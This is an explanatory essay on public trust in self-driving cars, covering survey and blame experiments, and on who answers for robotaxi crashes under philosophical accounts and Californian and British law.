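Waymo's ratio for injury crashes is about 5.6 to 1, higher than people in either country asked for. Its record is still too short to show whether it meets their stricter demand on deaths.

These ratios are based on the risk that people say they accept from human drivers, which is far below the risk they live with. Half of the Koreans accepted about 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, when the actual figure was 85. For self-driving cars, half accepted 2.2, which would make the cars 38 times as safe as Korean traffic was at the time. In China, the same calculation gives a factor of 376. Yet people in both countries travel by road every day, so their answers describe what they would like and are a poor guide to what they will tolerate.

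Liu, Wang and Vincent therefore ran a simpler test, asking 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi with either a human driver or a self-driving system, each as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the machine. Another 120 young Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. Their willingness to ride averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the result for the human driver, and they found the risk equally acceptable. But they still reported more fear, at 5.4 compared with 3.5 for the human-driven taxi.

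A car that is five times as safe can win acceptance and still frighten people. If people still resist a car that has passed the safety threshold they set, a better crash rate will probably persuade few of them. These people may have fears that statistics don't ease, or may care about other things, such as who is responsible for a crash. A regulator could not expect a five-to-one safety target to end the argument.

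Pew's figures do not yet prove that this has happened. Pew surveyed Americans, who never agreed to the threshold that the Chinese and Korean participants implied. Many of the Americans may also not know that any car has reached it.

### Why people ask for more than an average driver

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, surveyed a national sample of 1,745 Americans. Half considered a self-driving Uber or Lyft, and half considered a human Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Each person used a slider to show what share of the average driver's crashes the car or driver would have to avoid before they would accept a ride. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10 per cent of those crashes.

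Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. But launching the cars early would save few lives if hardly anyone rode in them, so public reluctance complicates the case for doing so.

Overconfidence may be one reason people demand that self-driving cars be so safe. A driver who thinks they are much safer than average would see a car that is slightly safer than average as a step down. In the same survey, the median respondent estimated that 66 per cent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

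Most drivers could really be safer than average, because drunk and reckless drivers pull the average down. A second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median participant claimed to drive more safely than 76 per cent of them. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median, so many of these people must have been wrong.

In the first survey, people's ratings of their own driving strongly predicted what they wanted from a self-driving car. For a car that avoids half of all crashes, people who thought they drove more safely than that had less than a quarter of other people's odds of accepting it. The link was weaker in the second survey, where people who ranked themselves above a self-driving car in the 75th percentile had a little over half of other people's odds of accepting it. When the driver at that rank was human, people who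 ranked themselves higher had about a fifth of other people's odds of accepting the driver.

In a third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence makes people demand so much of self-driving cars. They told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. This group then ranked itself, on average, at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for everyone else. It also set a lower standard for a human driver, but not a measurably lower one for a self-driving car. Overconfidence therefore cannot be the main reason people ask so much of machines, although stronger or repeated corrections might have had some effect.

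On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. The gap of 11 percentage points points to algorithm aversion, a preference for human over machine judgement even after seeing the machine do better. These studies tested a looser version of that idea, because nobody in them saw a machine perform. But the standard for the human was already 18 points above the median driver, which suggests that much of the demand comes from wanting a good driver when paying for a ride and has nothing to do with machines.

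Distrust and fear seem to contribute to that premium in different ways. In the Korean taxi experiment, lower trust statistically accounted for people's lower acceptance of the risk, and fear did not. For willingness to ride, fear accounted for about three times as much of the difference as trust did. The analysis correlates answers people gave in the same sitting, so it can't establish that fear made them refuse to ride. If it did, that would explain why someone might accept robotaxis on the road but never ride in one.

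Another proposed mechanism is that people are more outraged when a machine does harm. Shariff and colleagues, who did not measure outrage themselves, cite experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on reactions to safety devices that cause injury. People awarded higher damages when a smoke alarm started a fire than when a refrigerator did. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing to one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. People may feel similarly betrayed when a driverless car sold as a life-saver kills somebody. Smoke alarms are quite different from driverless cars, so experiments on blame offer a more direct test.

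### Who gets the blame

Those experiments appear to contradict one another. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues found that participants blamed the machine less. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one driving and the other standing by to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

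In one version, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. When a person and a machine shared the car, participants rated the person's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's on a 100-point scale. This held whether the person was driving or standing by, in studies of 786 and 382 people. In the other version, the main driver would have missed the pedestrian, but the standby driver wrongly swerved into them. Participants blamed the standby driver heavily, with no reliable difference between a person and a machine in that role.

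The size of the gap depends on the scenario. It fell from 17 points to about 4 when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and to under 3 in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

Peng Liu and Yong Du reached the opposite result in a 2021 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They described a crash in a car that shared driving with a person, and made either the automation or the person solely responsible. People blamed the automation more and found its behaviour less acceptable. But Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023) that the automation's error was described as a "malfunction" and the person's as "inattentiveness". The wording alone might explain the difference, because a malfunction sounds like a defective product, while most drivers have let their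 attention wander at some point.

Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University showed 206 people in Britain six incidents, such as a child running out between parked cars, each ending in a near miss, a minor accident or an accident with injuries. Half read that an experienced human was driving, and half that an advanced autonomous system was. The wording was otherwise the same, and both drivers had an "impeccable safety record". In five of the six incidents, people blamed the machine more, though not when the car had narrowly avoided a collision.

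The exception was when people stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus. Participants then blamed the human driver more than the machine. The Cardiff team suspected that participants expected a person to foresee this, because passengers often cross after getting off a bus, but expected machines to do better in sudden emergencies, where fast reactions count.

A second experiment, with 200 people, varied the warning signs. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped backwards. People blamed the human driver more when the warning signs were clear, and the machine more when the signs were weak. The pattern fits the explanation, but the effect was small and only just statistically significant.

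| Experiment | Who was driving | Who made the error | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine, missed correction | Person and machine together | Both | Person |
| Awad and Levine, wrong correction | Person and machine together | Standby driver | Standby driver, whether person or machine |
| Liu and Du | Person and machine together | One of them | Machine |
| Cardiff, five incidents | Person or machine alone | Left unclear | Machine |
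| Cardiff, bus | Person or machine alone | Left unclear | Person |

Most of the conflict between the studies comes from a difference in what participants compared. In Awad and Levine's main result, participants divided blame between two parties to the same crash. The Cardiff participants each judged one driver, and the researchers compared their answers with those of another group.

Awad and Levine's ratings show how both results can hold, because a machine can attract heavy blame on its own and adding a human supervisor reduces it. The machine's blame averaged 76 when it drove alone and killed someone, 60 when a person standing by also failed to act, and below 50 when the person was the main driver.

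*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, a study in *Scientific Reports*, found that participants held the driver mainly responsible for a crash even though they recognised that automation had made it harder to prevent. A company that has a person supervise the car may therefore escape some public anger, whether or not that person makes the car safer.

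Blame is also a poor indicator of trust, so someone can hold a robotaxi responsible for a crash and still be willing to ride in another. Among the Cardiff participants who judged the machine, those who had trusted self-driving cars more beforehand also trusted this one more after the incident, with correlations of about 0.6. But their earlier trust had almost no relation to how much they blamed the car.

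### A small say in what the machine does

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave algorithm aversion its name. In experiments they published in 2015, people could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human, and some of them saw the model's forecasts first. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than the human.

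People who object to robotaxis after a widely reported crash may be reacting similarly. But Dietvorst's participants watched the model make many forecasts and saw the correct answers, so they had good evidence that it was the better choice. Someone who sees a news report about one crash learns nothing about the journeys that ended safely.

In a second paper, the three researchers found that people seem more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Roughly half of the participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70 per cent chose it when they could move each forecast by a few percentile points, and the share stayed close to that when the limit was only two points. People who used the adjustable model also made better forecasts than those who relied on themselves.

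The two-point limit keeps people from doing much damage, but a similar limit is harder to set in a car. A passenger who can turn the wheel can cause a crash, and the experiments on takeovers give little reason to expect passengers to prevent many. Letting passengers choose the route, ask for gentler braking or tell the car to pull over when it is safe would be closer to the two-point adjustment. These options might reduce aversion with little loss of safety, although the finding may not carry over to cars, because forecasting a student's results involves none of the physical fear that the Korean participants reported.

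How people feel about giving up control also depends on what they are used to doing. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed representative samples of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and again in 2020. People who used ride-hailing apps, and so had already let someone else drive, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. In general, people were less willing to automate tasks they were used to doing themselves.

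Even so, giving up control of the car can't fully explain why people prefer human drivers. In the experiments by Shariff's and Liu's teams, people preferred a human taxi or ride-hailing driver to a self-driving car, even though they would have been passengers in both. A passenger can speak to a human driver, see whether they look tired and assume that they want to survive the trip too, but none of these experiments tested whether such things matter.

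### What Americans tell pollsters

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars for years. The table shows the share who said they were afraid to ride in one.

| AAA survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AAA changed its survey method, so AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* treats only the results from 2021 onwards as comparable. The fall in fear between 2019 and 2021 may therefore mean very little, and the changes within each period are more informative. Fear was declining until the fatal Uber crash in March 2018, then rose by ten points (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). It rose again between 2022 and 2023, by 13 points, according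 to figures in Teslarati. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said the association had not expected so large a change and pointed to high-profile crashes.

The recovery since then has been slight. AAA surveyed 888 people for its February 2025 edition, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so the drop from 66 to 61 per cent could be chance. According to InsideEVs, another 26 per cent were unsure and 13 per cent would trust the car. Many people preferred technology that leaves them driving. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, a summary of the same results, reports that 78 per cent wanted carmakers to prioritise better safety systems, and 13 per cent wanted them to prioritise self-driving.

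Knowing more about the technology doesn't seem to be enough to make people more confident in it. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports on a 2026 survey by the market research company J.D. Power. The share of Americans who could correctly define full automation had risen from 43 to 58 per cent in two years, but their confidence in it had not changed. However, people who can define full automation may still not know how often driverless cars crash.

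Concern about human drivers also does little to increase support for machine drivers. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) report that about half of Americans in a 2024 Pew survey thought people in their area were driving less safely than five years before. People who worried more about local driving were slightly more likely to rate artificial intelligence as the better driver, but they were also more wary of artificial intelligence in general, which cancelled out nearly all of the effect.

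### People who have taken a ride

The largest of the 2026 surveys covered 8,567 adults across the United States in February and March. Batur and Pendyala report the results for Arizona State University in *America meets the self-driving car*. About 25 per cent of adults would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, close to Pew's 23 per cent who would be at least somewhat comfortable. In the Arizona State survey, the share was 72 per cent among people who had already ridden in one and 21 per cent among everyone else.

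Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether a ride made people comfortable or whether they already were. Riders also differ from other Americans in ways that are associated with comfort. Of adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8 per cent had taken a ride, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 or over. People with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education or an associate degree, and men were more than twice as likely as women.

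Self-selection could in principle explain the entire gap. Riders made up 7 per cent of adults, so comfortable riders made up about 5 per cent, or a fifth of all adults who felt comfortable. All of them could have felt that way before their first ride. A company could measure how much a ride changes people's comfort by offering free trips to a random half of a group of volunteers and surveying everyone before and after.

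Seven per cent of American adults, or about 18 million people, said they had ridden in an autonomous vehicle. By the time of the survey, Waymo's cars had driven roughly 200 million miles without a driver, or about 11 miles for each of those people. That is barely enough for one trip each, and regular customers take many trips, though people also share cars. In Pew's survey, 5 per cent said they had ridden in a driverless car. Some respondents in both surveys were probably thinking of a shuttle with an attendant, or a Tesla steering itself under a driver's supervision.

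Past riders were also about three times as likely as other people to trust transport run by artificial intelligence, but just as likely to want the option of taking manual control if something went wrong. Three in four Americans wanted this option, and an equal share thought communities should have a say in how transport uses artificial intelligence.

Past Waymo riders rode without the control they say they want, so they did not require it to get in. They may see it as protection against an event they don't expect, just as people who rarely think about fires still want an extinguisher in the house.

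Ridership is better evidence of trust than a survey answer, because passengers put themselves at risk. Waymo could not make over a million trips a month in California if everyone who could call a car shared the distrust found in national surveys. But passengers are self-selected, and a small group who ride often could account for a large share of the trips. A ride also shows only that someone trusts the whole service, including its remote staff, enough to use it at the going price. The same passenger might not want the company to get rid of those staff.

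In AAA's 2025 survey, 53 per cent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Most Americans live outside the few cities with a robotaxi service, so most of them were predicting what they would do in a situation they had never faced. People can also refuse to ride for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cost.

Attitudes also vary between countries. In a 2019 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, about a quarter of people in China thought that fully self-driving cars would not be safe, compared with about half in the United States. These figures are old and predate several years of robotaxi service in both countries, but they suggest that distrust of machines is not a fixed human response. Yet Liu, Yang and Xu's participants, who set the very low limits on acceptable deaths, were also in China, so people can be optimistic about a technology and still demand that it be very safe.

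### Bias or reasonable caution

Much of this evidence seems to show bias. People are less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human driver. They still demand more of the machine after their opinion of their own driving has been corrected, and they feel afraid even when the machine is five times as safe as a person.

Participants had only the researchers' word for how safe the car was, though. Most people have long experience of human drivers and almost none of driverless cars, so it is reasonable for them to doubt a claim about a driverless car's safety more than one about a human driver's. That doubt could have affected their answers.

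Suppose a company claims that its car has a fraction *x* of the human crash rate. A passenger assigns probability *p* to the claim being wrong and the car being twice as dangerous as a human driver. Their expected risk, as a multiple of the human risk, is (1 − *p*)*x* + 2*p*. They should accept the car only if this is below 1. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Chance that the claim is wrong | Largest *x* the passenger should accept | How safe the company must claim the car is |
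|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.06 times as safe as a human driver |
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.3 times |
| 40% | 0.33 | 3 times |
| 45% | 0.18 | 5.5 times |

A passenger who thinks the company's claim is only slightly more likely to be true than false would therefore want a car claimed to be five times as safe as a human driver, even with no prejudice against machines. This result depends heavily on assuming that a bad car would be twice as dangerous as a human driver. If a bad car were less dangerous than that, the same doubt would justify a smaller margin.

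If the high demands come from caution, they should fall as people see evidence they trust, whereas demands that come from bias should persist. The surveys can't yet be used to tell the two apart, because they don't record whether respondents have seen the crash figures or believe them. AAA's results show little lasting decline in fear since 2021, but for most of that time there were few driverless miles to judge by, and the Insurance Institute's recount appeared only in 2026.

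The blame experiments fit neither reading completely. Participants assigned blame according to what they thought machines and humans were good at, whereas a blanket prejudice would have made them blame the machine in the bus scenario too. Their beliefs about these abilities could be out of date, since a driverless car may well have learned to slow down near a stopped bus, but better information could correct them.

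Fear and the wish for manual control look harder to change. Fear remained higher among the young Koreans who read that the taxi was five times as safe, so doubt about the car's safety seems to explain only part of that fear. Riders in the Arizona State survey were far more comfortable in the car but wanted manual control as much as everyone else. It is reasonable to want a way to take over from a machine that might fail, but passengers who take the wheel from a car that drives better than they do are more likely to be hurt.

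## Who answers for a crash when nobody is driving

A person in the driver's seat might be worth having as someone to hold responsible, even if they prevent few crashes. On this view, anyone a car injures deserves to have somebody answer for it, and only a human being can deserve blame or feel sorry. Crash rates can't refute this argument, because a fleet with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers still injures people, and they can still ask who was at fault.

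The answer depends on what "responsible" means. Danaher's 2016 article *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* separates causing harm from deserving blame for it, and both from bearing the consequences. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the same person causes the injury, deserves the blame, pays compensation and goes to prison. A driverless car can cause an injury, but it cannot pay compensation or sensibly be sent to prison, so somebody else has to pay and, if anyone deserves it, take the punishment. Somebody also has to correct the fault, which is more urgent in a fleet because every car may share it.

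### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and had a real choice.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
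3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility justly.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it behaves as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manual didn't mention galloping, but the dog isn't obviously defective either, because Sony designed it to learn.

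Matthias doesn't think a human supervisor would close the responsibility gap. He writes that if an expert could watch every machine, nobody would need the machines, and that some machines act too fast for anyone to control. He also argues that good average performance doesn't settle who should answer for a lift that goes wrong, even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly.

For a robotaxi fleet, the second step is the weakest. Companies generally train and test their software centrally and then send the same version to many cars, so a car does not rewrite its own driving rules on the road. The company also decides where the cars run and when to withdraw them. It can predict roughly how many crashes there will be, though not any particular one. At its recent crash rate and mileage, Waymo can expect about 11 injury crashes a month, whoever is at fault.

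A company that knows this and runs the service anyway can answer for that choice. Matthias says in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might similarly be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google, whose parent company owns Waymo. His argument still applies to individual employees. An engineer who trained one part of the software may have done nothing careless, and blaming that engineer for a crash would be unjust, as he says.

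Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that no one, including the machine, could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and could not control a system built to make its own choices. The commanding officer didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

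That premise doesn't apply to driving. Societies let people drive knowing that some deaths will be nobody's fault, and Sparrow accepts that such deaths happen even in war. He objects to weapons that typically cause them. A robotaxi company also differs from the commanding officer in his argument because it builds or chooses the software, sets the limits on its use and receives reports on what the cars do.

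Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. A company has a hierarchy too, and California requires it to certify its vehicles and describe its safety case, which creates a record of what it promised. But a company can divide a decision among so many managers that each makes only a small, reasonable part of it. The hierarchy helps only if someone near the top has the authority to stop the service and a duty to know when to stop it.

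### The wish to punish someone

Money is the easier part of the problem. Danaher accepts that a court may struggle to find anyone careless when a learning machine does something its maker couldn't foresee. But legislators can adopt strict liability, under which a company pays without anyone having to prove carelessness, or set up an insurance fund. He thinks punishment is harder, and argues as follows:

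1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or those who made them.
4. Usually neither will deserve it.
5. If people want a culprit and there isn't one, there is a retribution gap.
6. More robots will therefore open such a gap.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and matched the punishment to what the offender deserved. The fourth step depends on his view that someone deserves this kind of punishment only for intending harm, or for recklessness or gross negligence. A robot lacks the mental capacities for any of these. Its makers usually meant no harm, and if they were slightly careless, each member of a large team bears only a little of the blame.

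The argument works for many robotaxi crashes, but the gap is narrower than it seems. Many human drivers who injure someone also fall below the same threshold for blame, because a moment's inattention is ordinary carelessness. Their victims may receive compensation and see the driver fined, but seldom see anyone go to prison. The human drivers most clearly to blame are those who drink or race. An automated driving system does neither, so there is no such offence to punish when it drives.

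A company can also be reckless, for example by keeping cars on the road after its own tests show that they fail to stop for children. Danaher considers making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. He worries that this could punish people for what they didn't know. Critics say this happened to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes. Holding managers responsible might also delay robots that would save lives, and it would be hard to do when the developers are scattered groups. That last problem hardly arises with a company that runs its own fleet.

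*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind the argument and argues that the wish for retribution is a poor moral guide. Even if that is right, people will still want retribution, and Danaher's main practical fear is that they will seek it by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. Putting a human in the car makes that more likely, because that person can be blamed even if they had no power to prevent the crash.

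### Control without anyone at the wheel

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how much control people need to remain responsible for a machine. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had defined it. The two philosophers argue that a person's presence is not enough, because someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on has no useful influence over what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

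The first condition, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's test car in Tempe also failed this condition, because the reason not to hit a pedestrian applies outside a crosswalk too.

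The second is tracing. At least one person who helped to design or run the machine must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver can't control the car properly at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. In the same way, responsibility for a robotaxi crash could trace back to a decision to release software or start service in a new area.

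An organisation can fail the second condition even when its staff collectively know a system's limits and have responsibility for it, if no single person has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake if its engineers knew that the software misread school buses but the manager who approved the service did not.

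This argument suits a fleet best, and it doesn't require anybody in the car. A company could meet the tracing condition by naming an executive who sees the test results and can stop the service. The tracking condition is harder to apply because the two philosophers don't specify how reliably a machine must respond to reasons, which they say depends on the setting. They also warn that a machine under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. For example, a company in full control of its cars could knowingly accept too much risk.

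### People placed to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a serious objection to keeping a human for the sake of accountability. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by absorbing the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Elish finds this pattern in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments or sudden changes in the automation had helped cause them.

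If Elish is right, adding a person to the car can reduce accountability, because the public and prosecutors can blame that person, and the company that could fix the fault gets less attention. The Tempe crash partly fits this account. Uber's monitor was the only person prosecutors charged, though she had also neglected her job.

In a driverless fleet, the remote assistant is the person most likely to fill this role. The agent who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus did make a mistake, but the company designed the question and decided how much one person's answer should count. A victim's lawyers would probably still sue the company, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees do at work. The moral crumple zone can therefore protect the company's reputation, and perhaps its managers, better than its money.

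In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on matters such as bail and welfare benefits and concluded that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. Worse, he argues, the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets those who chose it shift the blame. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm suits the job, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

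The takeover experiments support Green's first claim when a person has only seconds to catch a car's mistakes. His second claim applies less to California's driverless permits, because the state requires the car to reach a safe stop without human help. It applies more when a company uses a remote assistant's confirmation to reassure people about a manoeuvre that is difficult for the car. His remedy resembles a safety case, in which the company would have to report how often its remote assistants are wrong.

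In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They list nine jobs the human could do, and the table applies their list to robotaxis.

| Job | Example for a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Correct the machine's errors | A monitor brakes for a pedestrian the car has missed |
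| Keep the system going or shut it down when it fails | A technician moves a stranded car |
| Give reasons for a decision | A manager explains why the cars left a district |
| Protect people's dignity | An injured person speaks to a human being |
| Take legal or moral responsibility | A named executive answers for the safety case |
| Stand in for human values | A person is present to reassure the public |
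| Slow the process down | A car waits for approval before passing a bus |
| Preserve a job | An attendant remains on the payroll |
| Link the machine with its users | An agent helps a passenger end a trip |

A person can do one of these jobs well and be useless at another. An agent who answers a firefighter's call in 30 seconds may be an excellent link between the city and the car, but could not have prevented a collision the car had half a second to avoid. It would be unfair to hold that agent responsible for the collision. Whoever is accountable needs knowledge and authority, which suggests a senior manager rather than anyone watching a screen or sitting in the car.

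### How the law can hold a company to account

Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, AB 1777 has allowed California police to send the manufacturer a notice that its car broke a traffic rule. The statute sets no fine for these notices, although *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes them as citations. The DMV mainly uses them to learn what the cars are doing. Ten notices for the same illegal turn suggest a software fault, and the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

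KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* reports that Colorado Representative Chad Clifford wants a clear way to ticket a car with no driver, so that a company does not have "more rights than an individual driver". Waymo has more than 100 driverless taxis in Denver. In September, one drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market as vendors were setting up, and another tried to drive through a construction zone days later. Waymo said it reviews each such event for ways to improve.

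Clifford's principle is fair, but a $200 ticket matters to most drivers and hardly at all to Waymo. Drivers can also lose their licences over repeated tickets, so equal treatment would have to include some threat to the company's permit. KUNC reports that lawmakers were still inviting views from companies and the public, and it doesn't describe a scale of penalties.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives each self-driving vehicle an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from the regulator commits a crime, and the individual it nominated to answer for that information may also be guilty. That individual comes close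 to being the person the tracing condition requires.

The act also protects the person in the seat, the "user-in-charge", who can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to respond in the time allowed. They also stay responsible for things like insurance and making children wear seat belts. The public may judge them more harshly than the law does, since Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers.

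Product liability and insurance deal with compensation. In California, someone hurt by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must prove the defect. The state also requires robotaxi companies to have at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the software's developer.

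### One crash under two sets of rules

Suppose an empty robotaxi turns right at a junction and hits a woman on a crossing. She breaks her hip and misses a year of work. The car's software had mistaken her for part of a parked delivery bicycle. A minute earlier, a remote assistant had correctly told the car that the lane was open.

In California, she would sue the company, probably arguing that the car was defective and that the company had been careless. She would need the car's data and an expert to explain it. The company has a strong reason to settle, because its recordings show her on the crossing. In Britain, once the full scheme is in force, she would claim from the insurer and would only need to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself. Under either system, her compensation could fall if she was partly at fault, for example by stepping out against a red signal.

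| Question | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays her? | The company or its insurer, after a settlement or judgment | The insurer, which may recover the money from the company at fault |
| What must she prove? | A defect or carelessness, and that it caused her injury | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |
| What can the police do? | Send the manufacturer a notice | Pass evidence to the regulator, or investigate a possible crime |
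| Who is likely to face punishment? | The company, through limits on its permit | The authorised company or the operator, through fines or limits on its authorisation or licence |
| Who must fix the fault? | The company, under pressure from the DMV or a federal recall | The authorised company, on the regulator's orders if necessary |
| What happens to the remote assistant? | Probably nothing, because the answer was right | Probably nothing, for the same reason |

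The woman would probably be paid sooner in Britain, because she wouldn't have to argue about software. She could claim in either place even though nobody was driving. Nobody is likely to go to prison unless someone in the company kept the cars running despite knowing that the software confused pedestrians with bicycles, or lied about it afterwards.

Requiring a company to fix a fault can do more good than punishing one driver, since a single update may correct thousands of cars. But the repair may not work, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed, so a regulator has to check the result and keep the power to stop the service.

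If the remote assistant had wrongly told the car that the crossing was clear, the woman would still claim from the company or its insurer. The assistant might lose their job, and a prosecutor might look for someone to charge. Before blaming the assistant, an investigator should ask what the camera showed and how long they had to answer. An assistant with a clear view and plenty of time deserves more blame than one who got a blurred image during a power cut.

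### What a company cannot lose, say or feel

A company can lose its permit to operate driverless cars, much as a dangerous human driver can lose their licence. California suspended Cruise's permits, which did the company far more damage than its fine. A company with a million trips a month at a hypothetical average fare of $20 would lose $20 million in revenue from a one-month suspension.

Suspension also takes every car off the road, including those that were driving more safely than the people who would replace them. Over 10 million miles, human drivers crashing at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 31 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars. The DMV's newer power to limit a fleet is closer to what a court does when it restricts a driver's licence. A permit can replace a licence fairly well if the regulator uses that power before someone dies.

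Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war have a right to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Families of road victims have a similar claim. A robotaxi's records of what its sensors detected and what it did next can replace a driver's explanation, and may be better, because a driver may forget or lie. But the company owns those records, and the Cruise case showed that employees may keep the worst part of a crash from the people who speak to regulators. Families therefore need an independent investigator who can get the data and explain it to them.

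When nobody is driving, a driver's apology is hard to replace. A remote assistant can apologise for giving a wrong answer, but has nothing to apologise for if the software failed alone. A chief executive can apologise for putting the car on the road, and that would mean something if the executive made the decision and could change it. But it wouldn't let the victim see the person who hurt them understand what they did, as a remorseful driver's apology might.

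Companies can be guilty of crimes. In 2020, the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. Its chief executive entered the pleas on the company's behalf. The company was fined about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison. In Britain, a company commits corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in the way it organises its work causes a death and senior managers played a substantial part. A robotaxi company could face such a charge, but again only the company would be convicted. Danaher points out that people are seldom satisfied when only a company is punished, and cites the calls to punish individual bankers after the 2008 financial crisis.

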